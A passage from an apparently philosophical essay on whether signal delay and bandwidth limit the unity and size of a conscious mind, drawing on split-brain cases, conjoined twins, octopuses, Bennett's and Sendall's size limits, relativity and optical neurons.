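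Elizabeth Schechter thinks there are two conscious thinkers in such a patient, but only one person. The writing on the hand is some of her best evidence, because a patient with a mere compulsion to write could just as easily have written on the table. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, she argues that neither thinker notices the other because we normally tell ourselves apart from others by which body we feel and control, and these two share a body. When that body does something unexpected, each thinker is likely to wonder what is wrong with "me".

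Bayne prefers a model in which patients have only one experience at a time, which switches between the hemispheres as attention shifts. He bases this mainly on experiments by Jerre Levy and colleagues, who showed patients faces made from halves of two different faces. Patients almost always responded to only one half, and showed no sign in their words or expressions of disagreeing with the answer. One objection is that patients rarely notice their experience switching. Bayne replies that brain damage can leave people unaware of its effects. In one study, people whose brain damage made them neglect their left side described Milan's cathedral square as they imagined standing in it, and left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing the other way, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described, without noticing the inconsistency.

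Michael Tye and Charles Marks hold that split-brain patients have one stream of experience in ordinary life and two during experiments. Bayne objects that entering a laboratory doesn't change the connections in a patient's brain. Godfrey-Smith finds the idea less strange, because if a mind is a pattern of activity, changing the flow of information might quickly split the pattern in two. But the callosum is still cut outside the laboratory, so something else would have to unify the two halves in ordinary life. Downey argues that patients make up for the missing callosum with factors outside the brain.

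If he is right, unity can survive very long delays. It takes around 200 milliseconds to begin an eye movement in response to something, so a glance that shows both hemispheres the same scene comes at least two 100-millisecond windows late. However, two hemispheres looking at the same scene might only have similar experiences, like two people watching a film. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, while they rested and watched 15 minutes of film clips in separate scans. The clips increased the correlation between activity in the two hemispheres, and not only in areas for sensation and movement. So shared surroundings can make activity in divided hemispheres more similar without connecting them.

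The remaining possibility is partial unity. For example, a patient might experience a mood together with each of two words, but not experience the two words together. Partial unity fits the mixture of separation and contact better than two completely separate streams do, but Bayne doubts that it is coherent. The experiments don't show which view is right, because each can explain why the patient says one thing and picks up another.

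### A centimetre of fibres

The case of a patient known as BT helps show how much of the callosum is enough to prevent any division that a complete cut may cause. His surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). This left about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, which mostly connects visual areas.

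*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared BT with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. The researchers expected him to do well on visual tests and badly on the rest. The table shows how many answers were correct when information had to cross between the hemispheres.

| Test | BT | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
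| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT also did equally well with either hand when he copied patterns with blocks or made gestures on command. TJ did only one trial of naming objects with her left hand, because she insisted that she felt nothing in it. But when she could answer with the same hand that was touched, she located all 26 touches correctly.

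These were short bedside tests, and the results weren't fully consistent. NR made gestures and copied patterns well with both hands despite his complete cut, perhaps because he had practised similar exercises or both hemispheres had these abilities before surgery. But the difference on the touch test is too large to dismiss as chance.

Brain scans gave a similar result. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) scanned patients at rest in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports the figures given here. Four patients had complete cuts, one had about 62% of the callosum left, and BT had about 10%. Activity in the two hemispheres was much less closely related after a complete cut than in 100 healthy adults, but looked nearly normal in both patients with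 partial cuts.

So unity may need only a small part of the usual bandwidth, but that part could still be hundreds of thousands of times the bandwidth of speech. If the callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, spread evenly, BT kept 20 to 25 million. Even at one bit per second each, they would carry at least 20 million bits per second. A conversation at 150 words per minute carries about 25 bits per second if each word is worth 10 bits.

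The tests also required very little information to cross. Showing which of five fingers was touched takes 2.3 bits. So we can't tell from BT's scores how much of his remaining bandwidth he uses, or whether he would have trouble with a task that needed more information to cross.

Time since surgery may matter as much as the number of fibres left. Researchers first tested BT nearly six years after his surgery. Some earlier patients with only the splenium left had trouble with particular tasks when tested within six months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain may have reorganized, but nobody tested him soon after the operation. Another patient, JKN, had lasting problems, perhaps because even less of his splenium remained.

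Christof Koch thinks BT's case supports integrated information theory, which predicts that consciousness splits suddenly at some point as the connection is cut. BT would be on one side of that point and the patients with complete cuts on the other. But a gradual change between 10% and zero would produce the same results in these patients. To tell whether the change is sudden, researchers would need many patients with between zero and 10% of the connection left.

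BT's case might also help show whether delay affects unity. Miller reports signs of "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the back, where signals could cross through the remaining fibres. If the direct route between two frontal areas was 10 centimetres and the detour is 30, the delay at 5 metres per second would rise from 20 to 60 milliseconds. A signal and its reply would then take 120 milliseconds, too long for a 100-millisecond window. If BT's experience is still unified, unity might not require every pair of areas to exchange signals within the window. But nobody has measured his delays, and the two areas might also communicate through areas between them.

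### Twins with a connected thalamus

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects one twin's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus lies deep in the brain and passes most sensory signals on to the cortex.

Susan Dominus described a test of this connection in The New York Times Magazine in 2011. When the twins were two, doctors covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a light in Tatiana's eyes. The visual part of Krista's brain responded, and the same happened with the twins' roles reversed. This is good evidence that visual signals cross the bridge, but it doesn't show that Krista saw the flash.

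The family and journalists make stronger claims. In their accounts, one twin can say what the other is looking at, and Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, reacts when Krista eats it. A 2017 CBC documentary also reported that each twin can move some of the other's limbs. At home, it is hard to rule out sounds, small movements of their joined heads, or familiarity with each other's habits as explanations. A careful test would show one twin a series of randomly chosen pictures while the other, with her eyes covered, tried to name them.

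If the reports are accurate, each twin might have her own experience of the ketchup, caused by the same signals, or the two might share a single experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that the twins have different personalities, and ask whether every pair of twins joined like this must contain definitely one conscious subject or definitely two.

The bridge's delay is probably short. At 5 metres per second, a signal would cross 5 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, less than many signals take within one brain. If the twins are two subjects, even partly overlapping ones, a short delay isn't enough to make a single mind. The bridge might carry too few signals, or it might matter that it joins their thalami instead of directly joining their cortices.

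### Eight arms and a brain

An octopus has around 500 million neurons, about two-thirds of them in its arms, but relatively few fibres connect the arms to the brain. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether an octopus contains one conscious subject or nine.

German Sumbre and colleagues reported in 2001 that when they stimulated octopus arms disconnected from the brain, the arms extended in much the same way as those of a freely moving octopus. An arm therefore doesn't need instructions from the brain for each part of the movement. This supports the many-subject reading only if such control involves experience, but a person's spinal cord also coordinates movements, and few people think it feels anything.

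The brain can still direct an arm closely. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to reach an arm through a maze for food. The octopuses could see the food, but the arm couldn't smell or taste it on the way, so they had to use vision to guide the arm along the correct path. If an octopus is a single subject, its arms might contribute to a single experience, or they might be skilled but unconscious parts that a conscious brain controls.

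The number of neurons in an octopus's arms doesn't settle whether the arms have separate experiences. The human cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. The arms' limited connection to the brain doesn't settle it either, as BT shows. The connection is probably also slow, because octopus nerves have no myelin. At 2 metres per second, a signal would take 250 milliseconds to travel along a half-metre arm. If the arms did have separate experiences, we wouldn't know whether the cause was the delay, the bandwidth or the arms' own processing.

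### Separating delay from loss of connection

Split-brain surgery raises the same problem, because cutting a tract reduces bandwidth and also forces the remaining signals onto other routes, which may be slower. Signals that the hemispheres exchange through hand movements or glances arrive later and carry much less information than those that cross the corpus callosum. If a patient's experience divides after surgery, any of these changes could be the cause.

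The bedside tests suggest that the main problem is too little information getting through, rather than delay. Patients have several seconds to name an object in their left hand. If the surgery had only delayed signals by half a second, they would name it half a second late, but they often can't name it at all. Allowing several seconds also limits what we can learn from BT, since a half-second delay wouldn't have lowered his scores.

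To test delay cleanly, researchers could adapt the experiment suggested for two linked brains, using an implant that delayed every signal crossing the callosum in either direction. They would vary the delay randomly between trials, so that the brain couldn't adapt to it, and separately vary the share of signals that got through.

| Signals delivered | No added delay | 200 ms added each way |
| --- | --- | --- |
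| All of them | Checks that the implant does no harm | Tests delay alone |
| One in ten | Tests bandwidth alone | Tests both together |

They would also have to track the patient's eyes and keep the hands apart to stop information from passing between the hemispheres outside the brain. Both hemispheres would need to keep working at their usual speed, or the delay ratio might not change as intended.

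No existing device could do this for 200 million fibres. A more realistic version would use a patient with a complete cut and an implant that carried only a few bits, such as which finger of the left hand had been touched. That might restore the patient's score on a touch test, and researchers could then test how delay affected it. A restored score wouldn't prove that the patient felt both hands together, though, just as someone can learn of a friend's headache by phone without feeling it.

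The full implant would allow a more revealing experiment. Suppose it delays signals by an extra 200 milliseconds each way, and "key" appears on the left 200 milliseconds before "ring" appears on the right. In the left hemisphere, the signal for "key" arrives just as "ring" does. In the right hemisphere, the signal for "ring" arrives 400 milliseconds after "key", twice the gap there would be if the words appeared together. If unity only requires the information to come together in one place, staggering the words should make them easier to experience together. If it requires prompt recurrent exchange, staggering them shouldn't help, because a round trip would still take at least 400 milliseconds.

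## Does signal speed set a maximum size for one mind?

If the parts of a mind have to respond to one another quickly, they can't be too far apart. Three recent proposals use this idea to calculate a maximum size for one mind. Each multiplies a signal speed by the time available, but they differ on how much time that is and which parts the signals have to travel between.

### Three ways to turn speed into distance

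Hunt and Schooler think small minds combine when they share a rhythm. In their paper on this theory, Hunt and Schooler also propose that the boundaries of a combined mind depend on the speed and frequency of the rhythms that connect its parts. The formula, which appears in Closer to Truth's *Hunt and Schooler's General Resonance Theory*, divides speed by frequency:

extent = v / f

This is the wavelength, the distance a wave travels in one cycle. Hunt and Schooler calculate it for several rhythms. Gamma waves that travel at 10 metres per second and repeat 40 times a second have a wavelength of 25 centimetres, enough to span a human brain about 15 centimetres across. Theta waves (3 metres per second, 5 cycles per second) have a wavelength of 60 centimetres. But the figure is only 9 millimetres for beta waves (0.23 metres per second, 25 cycles per second) and less than a tenth of a millimetre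 for fast ripples in a mouse's brain.

A brain has several of these rhythms at once. In *Calculating the Boundaries of Consciousness in General Resonance Theory* (2020), Tam Hunt says the slowest rhythm that the parts share sets the boundary. In the list above that would be theta, which allows a mind four times as wide as a human brain.

But nothing requires signals to cross a mind within one cycle. Distant brain areas synchronize in the beta range, although a beta wave at Hunt and Schooler's speed would cross only about a sixteenth of the brain per cycle. Areas can synchronize over many cycles, or because a third area drives them both, and long fibres carry signals much faster than a wave travels across the cortex. Hunt and Schooler's list also gives the wrong distance for vibrations in the protein tubulin, at 613 trillion cycles per second. Light travels about 0.0005 millimetres in one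 such cycle, so the listed distance of 4.9 millimetres would require 10,000 times the speed of light.

Hunt offers a simpler argument in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Has an Easy Part We Can Solve* (2021), an article for Nautilus. We can see about 20 changes per second, so information that takes longer than a twentieth of a second to reach us can only enter a later moment of consciousness. Light from a volcano erupting 20 miles away arrives in time, but light from one on Mars doesn't. A limit on how soon we can learn of an event is different from a limit on the size of a mind, since the nearby volcano isn't part of anyone's mind even though its light arrives in time.

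Sendall considers signals between the parts of the mind itself. He starts with whatever a given theory requires for unity, and looks for the smallest set of parts that meets the requirement while every part can influence every other. He then times the round trip between each pair. If Λ is the longest of these round trips and τ is the time within which the theory says they must finish, the condition is

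Λ ≤ τ

No signal can travel faster than light, so Sendall sets an upper limit of cτ, where c is the speed of light and τ is the length of the window. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, he puts this limit at 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> metres, "far larger than any terrestrial system". But the signal has to make a round trip, so the parts can be at most half that far apart. For a 100-millisecond window, that is 15,000 kilometres, slightly more than the Earth's diameter.

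Sendall claims only that theories which require these round trips for unity have to accept the limit, not that unity requires them. He also doesn't assume that a mind exceeding the limit splits in two. One smaller group of its parts might still meet the theory's requirement, or several groups might, or none.

### Deriving Bennett's limit

*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* gives the most detailed formula:

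D ≤ κvθ

D is the greatest distance between any two parts that contribute to the experience, v is the highest speed at which signals can travel between them, and θ is the integration window. κ (kappa) is a unitless number that depends on which parts must exchange signals directly.

The formula follows from one assumption about round trips. Suppose parts A and B have to exchange signals directly. If the outward signal takes a time η₁ and the reply takes η₂, Bennett requires that

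η₁ + η₂ ≤ θ

The shorter of the two times is at most θ/2. A signal can travel at most vθ/2 in that time, so A and B can be no more than vθ/2 apart.

If every part has to exchange signals directly with every other, the same limit applies to the two most distant parts, so the whole system can be at most vθ/2 across and κ is 1/2. If each part only has to exchange signals with a central hub, it must lie within vθ/2 of the hub. Two parts on opposite sides of the hub can then be vθ apart, so κ is 1.

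For other arrangements, let h be the number of direct links on the shortest route between two parts, taking the pair for which this number is greatest. Each link covers at most vθ/2, so

D ≤ h × vθ/2

and κ is h/2. Dividing both sides of Bennett's formula by vθ shows that it limits the delay ratio, D/(vθ), to 1 for a hub and 0.5 for exchange between all pairs.

The three proposals are closely related. If the window is one cycle of a rhythm, Bennett's limit for a hub is the same as Hunt's formula. Bennett's limit for exchange between all pairs follows from Sendall's condition if signals travel at speed v instead of the speed of light. At 10 metres per second and 40 cycles per second, the hub limit is 25 centimetres and the all-pairs limit is 12.5 centimetres, so a 15-centimetre brain meets only the hub limit.

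Bennett also simulated parts arranged in a circle, with a small random delay added to each signal. The system counted as integrated only if every required round trip finished within the window. Depending on the settings, the chance of success fell to half at a delay ratio between 0.86 and 1 for a hub, and between 0.41 and 0.5 for exchange between all pairs. The lowest hub figure came from 80 parts with random delays averaging 2% of the window. The simulation shows how little random delay it takes to lower the limit, but it isn't independent evidence for the formula, because Bennett defined success using the same round-trip assumption.

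### Brains, ants, conversations and implants

Bennett applies the formula to brains and ant colonies using rough figures. He gives only "milliseconds" for the ants' fast states, so the table uses one millisecond.

| System | Actual size | Signal speed | Window | Limit with a hub | Limit if all pairs exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, short window | 0.15 m | 10 m/s | 20 ms | 0.2 m | 0.1 m |
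| Brain, longer window | 0.15 m | 10 m/s | 50 ms | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Ant colony, fast states | 10 m | 0.01 m/s | 1 ms | 0.01 mm | 0.005 mm |
| Ant colony, slow states | 10 m | 0.01 m/s | 10,000 s | 100 m | 50 m |

With a 20-millisecond window, the brain is small enough for a hub but too large for exchange between all pairs. With a 50-millisecond window, it is small enough for both. The result also depends heavily on the signal speed chosen. At 5 metres per second, typical of long connections in an adult's cortex, a 20-millisecond window limits the size to 10 centimetres for a hub and 5 centimetres for exchange between all pairs, so the brain is too large for both. At 60 metres per second, the speed of the brain's fastest connections, the same window gives limits of 1.2 metres and 60 centimetres, and the brain is well within both.

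Strictly, v should be the highest signal speed available, since a faster signal could allow a larger mind than the formula permits. Bennett warns that underestimating v can produce false violations, and recommends using the 95th percentile of measured speeds. But a few very fast fibres might not carry enough information to unify an experience. The fact that an ordinary brain passes is therefore only weak support for the formula, because plausible figures could make it pass or fail.

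Ants communicate through touch and scent trails, so their messages travel about as fast as an ant walks. Crossing a 10-metre colony at one centimetre per second takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Bennett gives the delay ratio for the fast states as about 10<sup>3</sup>, but dividing 1,000 seconds by one millisecond gives 10<sup>6</sup>. Correcting this strengthens his case, because the colony fails by a much larger margin than he reports. The colony passes easily if the relevant states are slow, such as scent trails that last for hours.

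Converting delay into size can give the wrong result, as it does for people in conversation. If a short remark takes one second to say and understand, a remark and its reply take two seconds, or 40 windows of 50 milliseconds, so two people talking fail Bennett's round-trip test. But if v is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, the formula allows a group 17 metres across if they communicate through a hub, or 8.5 metres if everyone talks directly to everyone else, so people talking around a dinner table would be within the size limit.

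Bennett avoids this result by using an "effective" speed that includes the time spent speaking and understanding. If two people are a metre apart and a remark takes a second, that speed is one metre per second, and the limit is 2.5 centimetres. If they move to within a centimetre of each other, the remark still takes a second, so the effective speed falls to one centimetre per second and the limit shrinks to a quarter of a millimetre. They exceed the limit at every distance because speaking and understanding take so long, and their size and spacing have almost nothing to do with it.

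In Bennett's example of a brain-computer interface, electrodes in the motor cortex exchange signals directly with a processor a few metres away. A round trip takes 10 milliseconds, which is half of a 20-millisecond window or a fifth of a 50-millisecond one. Bennett calls the case marginal but thinks a single experience could span the brain and the processor. If the processor were elsewhere on a network and the round trip took 110 milliseconds, it would exceed both windows, and there would be two systems taking turns. Bennett writes that growing beyond the limit produces "a bigger committee."

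That calculation covers only the link between the motor cortex and the processor. For a brain region 10 centimetres from the motor cortex, signals travelling at 10 metres per second add 20 milliseconds to the round trip. The full round trip to the processor then takes 30 milliseconds, which is too long for a 20-millisecond window. But if the motor cortex counts as a hub, the system still satisfies Bennett's condition, because each link completes its own round trip within the window.

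### A chain of any length

This feature of the formula has stranger results for longer chains. Suppose 101 parts are in a row and each exchanges signals only with its neighbours. If signals travel at 10 metres per second and the window is 20 milliseconds, neighbours can be 10 centimetres apart. The two ends are 100 links apart, so κ is 50 and the formula allows a chain 10 metres long. A signal takes one second, or 50 windows, to travel from one end to the other, and a reply takes another 50 windows.

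Adding more links raises κ further, so the formula sets no maximum size unless we specify how many links a mind may have. A smaller κ makes the limit stricter, so Bennett seems to have it backwards when he suggests that larger brains might cope with delay by changing their wiring in a way that reduces κ.

Whether the chain counts as one mind depends on how unity works. If it is enough for each part's experience to be had together with its neighbours', a chain of any length can be one mind. But then the experiences at one end needn't be had together with those at the other, a pattern that Bayne and Chalmers suspect is impossible. If every experience in a mind has to be unified with every other, and unity requires prompt exchange, a chain much shorter than 10 metres is already too long to be one mind.

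Sendall's condition handles this better, because it times the round trip between every pair of parts, even when the signals pass through others on the way. No two parts can be more than vτ/2 apart, however they are wired. Bennett presents κ as an improvement on Sendall, who leaves the wiring implicit, but the long chain meets Bennett's condition only because of κ. However, with a 20-millisecond window and signals at 10 metres per second, Sendall's stricter condition excludes the human brain. Anyone who adopts it needs either a longer window or a reason to think that only some parts of the brain have to take part in each experience.

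### Chord and Arpeggio

Bennett's limit is conditional on a requirement he calls Chord, that all the ingredients of an experience be present together for at least one instant (co-instantiation). A weaker requirement, Arpeggio, allows ingredients to form one experience if they occur within the same window of time, even if they come one after another like the notes of an arpeggio. Suppose an experience of a moving red ball has two ingredients in the brain, a response to red that lasts from 0 to 30 milliseconds and a response to motion that lasts from 50 to 80. With a 100-millisecond window, they can form one experience under Arpeggio but not under Chord. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Chord also requires the parts that host the ingredients to exchange signals within the window.

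The logical difference resembles the one between "every member of the committee was in the office at some time on Tuesday" and "there was a time on Tuesday when every member was in the office". The second implies the first, but not the other way round. Bennett proves the corresponding result in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* and applies it to machines. A machine that can keep only three of ten ingredients active at once can get through all ten in four steps, but can never have all ten active together. If Chord is right, a strictly sequential machine can't have any experience that needs two ingredients at once, however fast it runs. Bennett adds that real machines aren't perfectly sequential, so someone still has to choose the level of detail at which to examine them.

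Bennett's case for Chord relies partly on Melloni and colleagues' experiments comparing seen and unseen words, and on Massimini and colleagues' experiments sending magnetic pulses into waking and sleeping brains. He also cites a 2013 measure of how complex the brain's response to such a pulse is. This measure tracks whether people are conscious in sleep, under anaesthetics and after brain damage.

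None of this is good evidence for co-instantiation. Melloni and colleagues measured synchrony, a steady time relation that two areas can have even if they are never active at the same instant. In the sleep study, the waking response moved from one area to another over about 300 milliseconds, which is closer to an arpeggio than to a chord. During sleep, one area lost its ability to affect others. So the sleep experiments, and the complexity measure based on similar pulses, are much better evidence that parts must exchange signals than that their states must coincide. Bennett accepts that the evidence doesn't prove Chord, and treats Chord as a working hypothesis.

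He also argues that Arpeggio is far too permissive. Over a long enough window, a river, a galaxy or an old rock could go through all the ingredients of some experience. But Bennett's wider theory already excludes rocks and rivers, because it requires a conscious system to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events, which they can't do.

His argument for exchange is better. Two distant neurons might happen to be in the right states at the same instant without either affecting the other. If that were enough for a unified experience, unity would not require any connection between them. And if two things never interact, it is hard to see why they would have to exist at the same time.

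This suggests a third option, which Bennett doesn't discuss. Perhaps the ingredients have to influence one another within the window but needn't all be present at one instant. The red ball's colour and motion could then form one experience if the responses to them affected each other within the window. The size limit would be the same, because its derivation uses only the round-trip assumption. Someone who rejects Chord's co-instantiation requirement therefore still faces the limit unless they also reject prompt exchange.

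### Can a longer window rescue a larger mind?

Doubling the window doubles the maximum size, so a great deal depends on Bennett's limits on the window:

D/(κv) ≤ θ ≤ τ<sub>p</sub>

Here τ<sub>p</sub> is how long the shortest-lived ingredient lasts. The window must be long enough for signals to make their round trips. Bennett uses the primate callosal delays as a rough minimum.

He estimates that states of the cortex last 10 to 100 milliseconds and uses 50 in his example. For a 15-centimetre brain with signals travelling at 10 metres per second, the window could then be 15 to 50 milliseconds with a hub, or 30 to 50 if all pairs exchange signals. But if the shortest-lived ingredient lasted only 10 milliseconds, no window would work, and by this test the whole brain couldn't have one experience.

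A larger mind can have a longer window if its states last longer, just as a uniformly slowed brain could. An ant colony's scent trails and division of labour can persist for around 10,000 seconds, and a 10-metre colony with a hub needs only 1,000 seconds. Bennett resists the conclusion that the colony might pass. He says colony-wide statistics aren't grounded in a single physical state the way a pattern of neural firing is.

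Bennett, however, defines an ingredient as any property that a system's complete physical state either has or lacks at an instant. "More than 60% of the ants are foraging" is such a property. A neuron's firing rate is arguably a worse candidate, because nobody can determine a rate from a single instant. This doesn't make the colony conscious, and it may fail Bennett's other requirements, but not because its signals are too slow for its size.

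The upper limit on the window is also less firm than it looks because, as Bennett acknowledges, Chord doesn't strictly require ingredients to last. They only have to coincide once, and states that come and go may do so by chance. Suppose two neurons are each active 10% of the time, independently and for 10 milliseconds at a stretch. The chance that both are active in a given 10-millisecond step is 1%. The chance that this happens at least once is about 10% in a 100-millisecond window and 63% in a one-second window. A longer window therefore makes co-instantiation more likely for states that recur. Ruling out long windows requires a further explanation of why a chance coincidence late in the window doesn't belong to the same moment.

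### Whose instant?

Co-instantiation requires distant parts of a mind to be in the right states at the same instant. But according to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* avoids the issue by numbering the steps of "objective time" and counting two events as simultaneous if they occur at the same step. This works if there is one correct numbering for the whole system, but under relativity there isn't one.

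The size of the disagreement is easy to calculate. Suppose two events are a distance L apart and simultaneous for someone at rest relative to the brain. For an observer moving at speed u along the line between them, the time between the events is

uL / (c²√(1 − u²/c²))

The table applies this to a brain 15 centimetres across and to a mind the size of the Earth.

| Observer's speed | Disagreement for a brain | Disagreement for an Earth-sized mind |
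| --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner, 250 m/s | 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup> s | 35 nanoseconds |
| Earth in its orbit, 30 km/s | 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> s | 4 microseconds |
| Half the speed of light | 0.3 nanoseconds | 25 milliseconds |

Faster observers disagree more about the timing of distant events, but all observers agree on the order of two events if light has time to travel from one to the other. Light crosses the brain in half a nanosecond, so if two brain states overlap for longer than that, every observer agrees that they overlap. Such states last for milliseconds, so observers would rarely disagree. But light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter. Two states on opposite sides of an Earth-sized mind could overlap for 30 milliseconds by the mind's own clocks, yet not overlap for some fast-moving observers.

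Alexander Pruss thinks even a tiny difference in timing between frames of reference matters. Pruss (2020) imagines someone who hears a sound and feels a pinch, which involve different parts of the brain. The two begin together in one frame, but one begins first in others. It seems wrong that the order of someone's experiences should depend on the choice of frame, so he suspects that the physical facts don't determine the order. In a later post, *An argument for dualism from Special Relativity and unity of consciousness* (2025), he uses two experiences that overlap very briefly to argue that the mind isn't physical. He says there is always an absolute fact about whether two conscious states are simultaneous, and that a spread-out brain couldn't determine it.

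A reader commenting on another of Pruss's posts (Pruss 2017) points out that the parts of a brain are at most about a billionth of a light-second apart, while experience changes over about a tenth of a second. Pruss answers a similar point by saying that experiences still begin and end, and that two of them could begin close enough together for their order to depend on the reference frame.

A materialist's best reply is to deny that experience is so precisely timed. If a person can't tell which of two events a millisecond apart came first, we have little reason to believe that there is an absolute fact about their order when they are half a nanosecond apart. Pruss himself suggests another reply. A computer's circuits take time to respond, but a shared clock lets a programmer treat each tick as a single instant. A brain with a similar clock could have its own timeline of experience, though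 Pruss doubts that brains have such a clock.

Sinhababu (2023) draws a different lesson from relativity in *Qualia share their correlates' locations*. He assumes that an experience happens at the same time as its correlated brain activity in every reference frame. Two events in different places can't be simultaneous in every frame, so he concludes that the experience must be where the activity is. If he is right, an experience that depends on activity across 15 centimetres of brain is itself spread across 15 centimetres, and whether its parts are simultaneous depends on the reference frame. Geoffrey Lee's *Consciousness in a Space-Time World* (2007) also belongs to the small literature on relativity and consciousness.

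Defenders of Chord can respond by measuring simultaneity with clocks at rest relative to the mind. That is sensible for a brain, whose parts barely move relative to one another. But if a mind's parts moved fast relative to one another, no single set of clocks would be the obvious choice.

The requirement of prompt exchange avoids this problem because Sendall times each round trip on the sender's own clock, and all observers agree on what that clock reads when the signal leaves and when the reply arrives. This is another reason to prefer a size limit based on exchange alone.

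### Late revisions and successive notes

In the experiments on late revision, what people saw depended on events about 80 milliseconds later, or on a magnetic pulse up to 400 milliseconds later. These results don't rule out Chord, because the ingredients it requires to be present at one instant are states of the brain, not events in the world. When someone sees a flash in a place that depends on how a ring moves afterwards, the brain can still hold a trace of the flash when it registers the later movement. The two traces can then be present together, as in Lee's account of how the brain detects the order of two notes.

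Late revisions cause more trouble for Bennett's numbers. If a trace of the original lines lasts 400 milliseconds and counts as an ingredient, some ingredients last much longer than his range of 10 to 100 milliseconds. If all of them lasted that long, the limit at a signal speed of 10 metres per second would rise to 4 metres with a hub, about 27 times the width of a human brain. If the trace is unconscious and doesn't count, Bennett needs a way to tell which brain states are ingredients. Both the size limit and his proposed test of Chord depend on which states count. The test is to look for a unified experience whose ingredients all occur in the window but never coincide. Such cases should be common if the ingredients are nerve impulses, which last about a millisecond, but there may be none if the ingredients are slower changes in the voltage of many neurons.

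Dennett and Kinsbourne would object earlier in the argument. If there is no exact moment when a person becomes aware of something, it is unclear which instant has to contain all the ingredients. Bennett can reply that Chord requires only some instant within the window, but then the window must have a beginning and an end.

The most direct conflict is with views that an experience takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* contrasts these with a cinematic model, in which experience consists of momentary snapshots. Power (2010), in *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity*, argues from special relativity that experience is extended in time and can't be static. Dainton's account of hearing one note give way to the next is another such view.

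Suppose someone hears three notes, each lasting 100 milliseconds, as a short rising phrase. On one description, the experience has three successive parts, each ending when its note does, so the parts are never all present at one instant even though the person experiences one phrase. Someone who accepts this description has to reject Chord. Bennett can use Lee's point about traces to answer that the experience of the phrase depends on traces of all three notes being present at the end. Both descriptions fit what the listener reports. Recording the brain could show whether the traces last long enough to overlap, but not whether the experience of the phrase happens only when they overlap.

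## Would light or electric fields in place of nerve signals change the answer?

A different medium could affect the unity of a mind through its speed or its physical nature. Light travels much faster than a nerve impulse, so it would shorten the delays between distant parts, as would any equally fast signal. The medium's physical nature might matter if, as some researchers think, the brain's electromagnetic field unifies experience because a field, unlike a collection of nerve fibres, is already a single thing.

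These claims can conflict. If only delay matters, a brain wired with optical fibre could be thousands of kilometres wide and still have one experience. But if a field has to do the unifying, the same brain might have no unified experience, because its neurons would be too far apart for their fields to overlap.

### How many neurons can a signal reach in one cycle?

Jeffrey Shainline, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, designs artificial neurons that compute with superconducting circuits and communicate with light. Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018), in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, estimate how many of these neurons could work together. Suppose a network oscillates f times a second and its signals travel at speed v. One neuron can influence another within a single cycle only if the distance between them is no more than

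d = v / f

This is the same formula that Hunt and Schooler use for the boundary of a mind. Shainline and his colleagues treat d as the width of the "neuronal pool", the set of neurons close enough to synchronize within a cycle. If the neurons form a flat sheet and each is w wide, the pool contains about

N = (v / fw)²

When we compare two networks that oscillate at the same frequency, f cancels out, and only signal speed and neuron width matter.

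| | Human cortex | Optical network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal speed | 2 m/s | 300,000 km/s |
| Neurons and area | 16 billion in 0.095 m² | 1 million on a wafer 30 cm across |
| Width per neuron | 0.0024 mm | 0.27 mm |

The optical signals are 150 million times as fast, but the optical neurons are about 110 times as wide, because optical parts can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light. Dividing 150 million by 110 gives about 1.3 million, and squaring that gives 1.8 trillion. This is the basis for the claim that light allows a trillion times as many neurons in the pool.

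The estimate is sensitive to the speeds chosen. The ratio falls to about 130 billion if nerve signals travel at 5 metres per second, typical of long connections in an adult's cortex, and light travels at its speed in optical fibre. In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, Shainline (2018) compares connections instead of neurons and gets a ratio of about ten billion. The ratio is lower because each optical neuron would have about 200 connections on average, compared with 10,000 for a neuron in the cortex.

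Shainline checks the formula against the brain. At 6 cycles per second, it gives a pool of 19 billion neurons, close to the 16 billion in the human cortex. But the slow rhythms he considers range from 4 to 8 cycles per second, and over that range the pool shrinks from 43 billion neurons to 11 billion. At 40 cycles per second, it would include less than 3% of the cortex. The formula also assumes a flat sheet, whereas the cortex is folded and its long fibres take shorter routes than a flat sheet allows.

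Shainline notes that a stricter condition, requiring a reply within the cycle, would halve the distance. Both pools would then have a quarter as many neurons, so light would keep the same relative advantage. He also accepts that a distant neuron could copy a rhythm after any delay, but thinks information that arrives more than a cycle late is of little use for integration. He is writing about cognition, though, and a large pool would be a single conscious subject only if unity depends on this kind of exchange.

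### From a room to a planet

A signal and its reply had to fit within 100 milliseconds, which limited how far apart the supersquid's limbs could be. If responding takes no time, the same time limit gives these maximum distances for other signals.

| Signal | Speed | Greatest distance apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axon at Shainline's speed for the cortex | 2 m/s | 10 cm |
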